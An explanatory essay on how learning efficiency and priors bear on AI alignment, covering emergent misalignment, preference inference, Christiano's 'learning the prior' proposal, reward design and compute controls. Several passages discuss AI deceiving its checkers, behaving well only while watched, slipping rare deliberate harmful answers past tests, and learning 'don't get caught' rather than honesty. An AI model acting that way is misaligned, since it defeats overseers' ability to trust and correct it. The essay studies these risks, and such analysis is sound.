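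The prior can also change during training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that training can transform, preserve or erase a network's initial preferences. For emergent misalignment, the relevant prior is therefore the one the model has just before fine-tuning, which reflects all its earlier training.

Researchers can partly infer a model's prior from its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activity on each question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well the model would behave on that question afterwards. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The fine-tuning data mattered too, since the same model behaved differently after training on different datasets.

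The effects of small changes in wording are harder to predict. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of Betley's questions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, scores for versions of the same question had a typical spread of 52 to 74 points, and distance from the training data no longer predicted them. A more detailed measure did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in three models, but the researchers needed answers from the misaligned model to fit it, so a developer can't use it as a warning before fine-tuning.

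Even a test given after training may miss what has changed. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers gave no misaligned responses to the usual eight questions but had become considerably more deceptive.

Companies face the same difficulty with the models they release. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Such tests help with known failures, but developers still have to guess which other situations might expose an unknown prior.

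## What stronger priors would mean for alignment

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want, and a learner with human-like priors might be able to work that out from a few examples. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, other people assume that small classes mattered and alphabetical order didn't. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses this example to explain a weakness in the standard way of training AI models on human choices, which represents each option as a long list of numbers and treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

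### Learning preferences from 20 choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues built a prior about people's reasons and tested it on moral dilemmas. A language model read pairs of actions, wrote reasons someone might have for preferring each one, and condensed these into ten themes, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The researchers then worked out how the 4,096 numbers representing an action encoded each theme. This let them describe a person's preferences with ten weights instead of 4,096.

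They asked 450 people to make 20 choices each between two actions, and measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't seen. For people who only made choices, predictions were 8.1 percentage points more accurate with the ten themes than with ten random directions.

Other participants also gave feedback. After each choice, they saw three conclusions the model would draw about their preferences, and in one version they could keep or remove each of them. The method then found the weights θ that minimised

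misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − m‖²

Here m is the set of weights that the feedback suggests, and λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms. The final term acts as a bell-curve prior centred on m. Each new choice adds to the misfit but not to the prior, so the prior should matter most when there are few choices. In the experiment, the model with feedback started well ahead of the one without it, and the lead shrank as the number of choices grew. With better-tuned settings, keeping or removing conclusions still added 4.5 points when the model had nearly all 20 choices to learn from.

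However, this person also judged three conclusions for each of the 20 choices. With those 60 extra judgements, they supplied more information than someone who only made choices.

In a parallel study, 449 people chose between films. The ten themes again improved accuracy, by 6.8 points, but keeping or removing conclusions did not. People still preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback. A person's approval of how a system describes their values is therefore weak evidence that the system can predict their choices.

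The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options varied most, which a standard statistical method can find without using any information about human reasons. These directions did as well as the themes on films and slightly worse on dilemmas. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring unimportant differences, whether or not the remaining ones resemble human reasons.

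### Models that see similarity as people do

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied a more basic kind of human-likeness, whether a model and a person agree about which things are similar. They imagine a teacher describing a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a lorry?" A student with a different sense of similarity will misread some of the answers. If the student misreads a fraction ε of them, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

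1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A student who misreads 10% needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who misreads none, and a student who misreads 30% needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, no number of answers is enough. At 90%, the figure falls back to 1.9, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts that models very similar to people or very different from them should learn faster than those in between.

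Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image-recognition models, using over 425,000 human judgements of similarity. The models learned new categories from one to 80 examples each. As predicted, both the most and the least human-like models did better than the middle group, even after allowing for how well each model did on its original task. The most human-like models also did better on unusual images, such as sketches.

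The theory may not explain why the least human-like models did well, since it seems unlikely that many image models disagree with people more than half the time. Still, the result means fast learning doesn't show that a model's prior is human-like. The comparison also can't show whether similarity to people caused the better learning. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) gives more direct evidence, because existing models learned better from few examples after being trained to be more human-like.

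Both studies concern pictures. Grouping animals as people do helps a model start to interpret what someone means by "dog", but inferring what that person wants requires much more.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function describes what the person wants, and a planner describes how they turn those wants into actions, including their mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

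Suppose someone always chooses cake over fruit. Each row of this table predicts that behaviour perfectly, but the right way to help the person differs from row to row.

| What the person wants | How they choose | How an AI should help |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | They pick what they want most | Bring cake |
| Fruit | They pick what they want least | Bring fruit |
| Neither | They follow a fixed habit | No need to do anything |
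| Good health | They give in to temptation | Help them resist |

Watching the person choose cake a thousand more times or watching them in new situations wouldn't help, because for any behaviour and any set of values, there is some planner that would turn those values into that behaviour. The AI can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is some set of values under which its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss.

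Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many fit the data, doesn't work for inferring what people want from what they do. Suppose the shortest description of everything a person does takes 1,000 bits. Any explanation that reproduces this behaviour must be at least about that long. The empty explanation that "they want to do exactly what they do" adds perhaps ten bits. An explanation with realistic goals and weaknesses also has to specify which actions are mistakes. If that brings its length to 1,100 bits, a prior that halves with each added bit makes the empty explanation 2^90 times more probable.

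Reversing an explanation also adds very little complexity. If the realistic explanation is that someone wants good health but gives in to temptation, one can swap every want for its opposite and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, and the predicted behaviour stays the same. If the reversal takes three extra bits to describe, the reversed explanation is an eighth as probable as the original, and no observation can change that ratio.

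These lengths depend on the language used to write the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the realistic explanation would be the shortest in some languages, but choosing a language for that reason would itself supply a prior about people.

They conclude that designers have to build in assumptions about human values or human error. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A language model may well have learned many of them from text. But someone still has to decide to treat these judgements as evidence about values, not just as more behaviour to predict.

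Wojtowicz and colleagues' method makes one such assumption, that people's choices reflect their preferences apart from random errors. If someone regularly gives in to temptation, the method will count the temptation as a preference unless the person corrects it.

### Christiano's proposal to use a human prior

In two blog posts from 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that neural networks use the wrong prior and that this is a safety problem. The prior depends on details such as the network's structure and training method, which nobody chose to match what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data. Networks therefore need more data than they would with a better prior, and may generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse.

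*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes one way this could be dangerous. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions and check its answers. A policy of giving true answers and a policy of giving the answers that look best to the people checking would fit the training data equally well. Christiano suspects that the second policy may be simpler for a network to learn, because it involves only things that people can check. If the model learned that policy, the developers would get misleading answers to the questions they couldn't check.

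The other danger is that a model might predict well only as a means to a different goal. Many goals would give it a reason to do so while people were watching, and some of them may be simple enough for training to find. Once the model no longer needed to predict well, it could act on its real goal.

Christiano proposed getting the prior from people directly. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the method with an example. A company has labelled photographs of dogs, and every husky in them is standing on snow. It wants to label a new set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a dog with a lot of white pixels beneath it. The method tries to prevent this as follows:

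1. Write out many candidate instructions for labelling dogs, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible each set of instructions is, and train a model to imitate their ratings.
3. Give people a photograph and a set of instructions, ask how probable each label is if the instructions are true, and train a model to imitate those answers too.
4. Search for the instructions z with the highest total of log(prior plausibility of z) + the sum of log(probability of each correct label, given z).
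5. Give the winning instructions to people and have them label a random sample of the *new* photographs.
6. Train a model on those labels and use it for the remaining new photographs.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule with a human prior. Suppose the wolf instructions and the snow instructions both give each of 100 husky photographs a 95% chance of its correct label. The logarithms of those probabilities then sum to −5.1 for both. If people consider the wolf instructions 10% likely and the snow instructions one in a million, adding the logarithm of each prior gives totals of −7.4 and −18.9, so the wolf instructions score higher.

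The networks in this method only imitate people on questions like those people have already answered. Generalizing from snow to grass depends on human judgement, because people found the instructions plausible and then applied them.

### Objections to learning the prior

The method is harder than the dog-breed example suggests. An image network has learned a great deal that nobody has put into words, so a full set of instructions might be extremely long. Searching through long texts is also much harder than adjusting a network's weights, because no gradient shows which change of wording would help. Barnes considers replacing the text with a network whose parts have labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would then judge whether the labels and connections made sense together. But it isn't clear that anyone could label a network well enough to convey everything it has learned.

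People would also struggle to say how plausible a very long document is. If it contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.004%. Real statements depend on each other, and judging a few at a time doesn't show how plausible they are together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows why with an example like this one, about a four-sided die. If the three statements are "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 1 or 4", any two are both true a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is "it shows 2 or 3" instead, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three never are, so someone who had checked every pair couldn't tell the two cases apart.

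About a year after the original posts, Christiano changed part of the plan, writing that the instructions would probably have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. If so, the method needs much the same tools as interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned. Barnes described the idea as a research direction and said in an interview that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

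The method also may not remove the more serious of Christiano's two dangers. It rewards a model for answering as people would, but a power-seeking model could give those answers until it had a chance to act differently. Testing on a random sample limits the average error but not the harm from a rare, deliberate one. A model that gives one disastrous answer in a million would probably pass a test with 1,000 questions.

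A human prior can also be wrong. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist's experiment and learns little from it because of wrong assumptions about matter. An AI given the alchemist's prior would generalise in a way that the alchemist endorsed and still get the chemistry wrong.

### What would change if AI learned from less data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing it from the training data. This becomes harder as models need fewer examples. Suppose 10,000 documents describe a dangerous technique and a filter removes 99.9% of them. The ten that remain are too few for a model that needs 1,000 documents to learn the technique, but enough for one that needs ten. A model with a good general prior might also work the technique out from related harmless material, or by practising, as AlphaZero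 learned chess without human games. However, a model can be dangerous without learning as efficiently as a person. The LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap points out that a developer can compensate with more data and computation.

A fast learner could also change considerably after its developers had tested it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Patel adds that copies of it could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned. Tests before release would cover only the system as it was before it learned any of these jobs. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a few thousand examples can already change a model's behaviour well outside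 the subject of those examples. Combining what the copies learned could also spread one copy's mistake to all of them.

Smaller training sets would be easier to inspect. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 100 million words in about 6,700 hours, or a little over three years of full-time work. A team could finish in a few months. Reading 40 trillion words at the same rate would take over a million years. But the data would explain less of the model's behaviour, because more of it would come from the prior. A reader might find nothing wrong with any of the documents and still not know how the model would generalise from them. Each document would also have more influence, so missing a bad one would matter more.

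Stronger priors would help alignment mainly by reducing the number of judgements people need to make, so they could make each one more carefully. With 1,000 hours of expert time, a company can collect 10,000 judgements that take six minutes each or 100 that take ten hours each. An expert might be able to check a long piece of research or a complicated plan in ten hours, but not in six minutes. Needing fewer judgements would also make it practical to learn the values of individuals or small groups separately, instead of averaging everyone's together.

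Efficient learning would speed up harmful changes as well as helpful ones. A developer could correct a mistake with a few examples, and someone else could undo the correction with a few more. The benefit therefore depends on who can give the system new examples and whether it treats them all as equally trustworthy.

### Generalisation and rewards

Sutskever suggests that better learning might solve much of the alignment problem. He says alignment is hard partly because a system's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are both fragile, and he asks whether both problems are instances of "unreliable generalization". People generalise much more reliably than models do, so whatever makes people good at learning might also help an AI understand values. He presents this as an open question.

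He may be right about some failures. A model that is polite to a user in every test but rude in an unusual situation has generalised badly, and a better prior could fix that. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a different problem, in which an AI could predict everything a person does in every situation and still have no basis for deciding which actions were mistakes. An AI could also understand very well what people want without caring about it, as a skilled con artist does.

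Sutskever thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people. He says the AI would itself be sentient, and that the most efficient way for a mind to model others is with the same circuits it uses to model itself. This amounts to a claim that a certain kind of learner has an inductive bias towards concern for others. But the AI might not be sentient, and modelling someone's feelings doesn't necessarily lead to kindness. Patel also objects that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so an AI that cares about all sentient life might not put human interests first.

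Byrnes puts more emphasis on what the system is trained to pursue. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he predicts that AI research will return to reinforcement learning agents that learn more like the brain does. He argues that a tiny part of these agents' code can determine the outcome. For example, if a program gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, swapping the two signs would make it become expert at losing instead of winning.

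A good prior about the world makes an agent better at pursuing whichever reward it has, but doesn't help make that reward the right one. Byrnes believes that a powerful agent with the wrong reward wouldn't care whether people lived or died, and that nobody knows what the right reward is.

He gives the example of punishing an AI for lying. The AI can be punished only when somebody catches the lie, so it receives the same rewards whether its designers meant "don't lie" or "don't get caught". As with the huskies, the training data fits both rules, so which one the AI follows depends on its prior. A more efficient learner might find out sooner which lies go unnoticed.

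However, people often turn out honest and kind, even though their inborn rewards must have the same limitation. Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as evidence that rewards can produce something other than ruthless pursuit of a goal. If researchers understood how evolved rewards do this, they might build something similar. But Byrnes says only that people are compassionate "at least, sometimes". A failure rate that society can tolerate in individuals could be unacceptable in a system with millions of copies.

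He assumes that future AI will mostly be such agents, which he considers much harder to align than language models. One reader replied that the same question already matters for language models. Pretraining gives them many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning selects among these. On this view, a strong prior over human characters helps only if the reward selects the right one.

The LessWrong essay suggests a possible safeguard for agents that plan. Developers could keep the part that predicts the world separate from the part that chooses actions, and train the predictor only on what happens, never on reward. Training would then not push the predictor to distort its forecasts. This might make the agent's beliefs easier to trust, but it wouldn't correct a bad reward.

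### Whether efficient learners would weaken computing controls

Governments can try to control advanced AI through the computing power used to train it. In the interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on such controls, explains that current chip restrictions target the chips used for AI training in data centres, not the simpler ones in weapons. These controls work only if dangerous systems need many of these chips.

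Byrnes doubts that they will. His *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Regulators watching large data centres would miss it. He has guessed that a single gaming chip could be enough. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper limit on what human-level AI requires, since the brain shows that no more is necessary. Estimates of the amount vary widely. The post mentions a forecast several orders of magnitude higher than its own, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that very little would be enough.

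The LessWrong essay disagrees with Byrnes because most known ways of saving data use more computation. Suppose a new method needs a thousandth of the data but requires a model 100 times larger and 30 passes through the data. It would use 100 × 30 / 1,000 = 3 times as much computation. The essay estimates that training human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer chip can provide, so controls on training should remain useful.

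The savings that researchers have measured so far support the essay, but they are weak evidence about the undiscovered methods that Byrnes expects. The brain learns from little data, so if his estimate of how much computation it uses is right, a method that is efficient in both data and computation must exist.

Even then, the first human-level systems might come from the largest data centres, because a company with a huge budget can afford to use an inefficient method before anyone finds an efficient one. Controls would matter during that period. One reader of the essay also thought a gaming chip would probably take years or decades to train such a system, even if the model fitted in its memory.

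Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. The essay expresses less confidence in controls on running models and suggests that a human-level model might eventually run on a consumer chip. It predicts that such a model couldn't improve itself much on the same hardware, because serious learning would still require a lot of computation. Sample efficiency matters most for regulation here. If a small model could learn new skills from a few examples with little computation, someone could take a model that had passed its tests and teach it something dangerous at home, without using a data centre.
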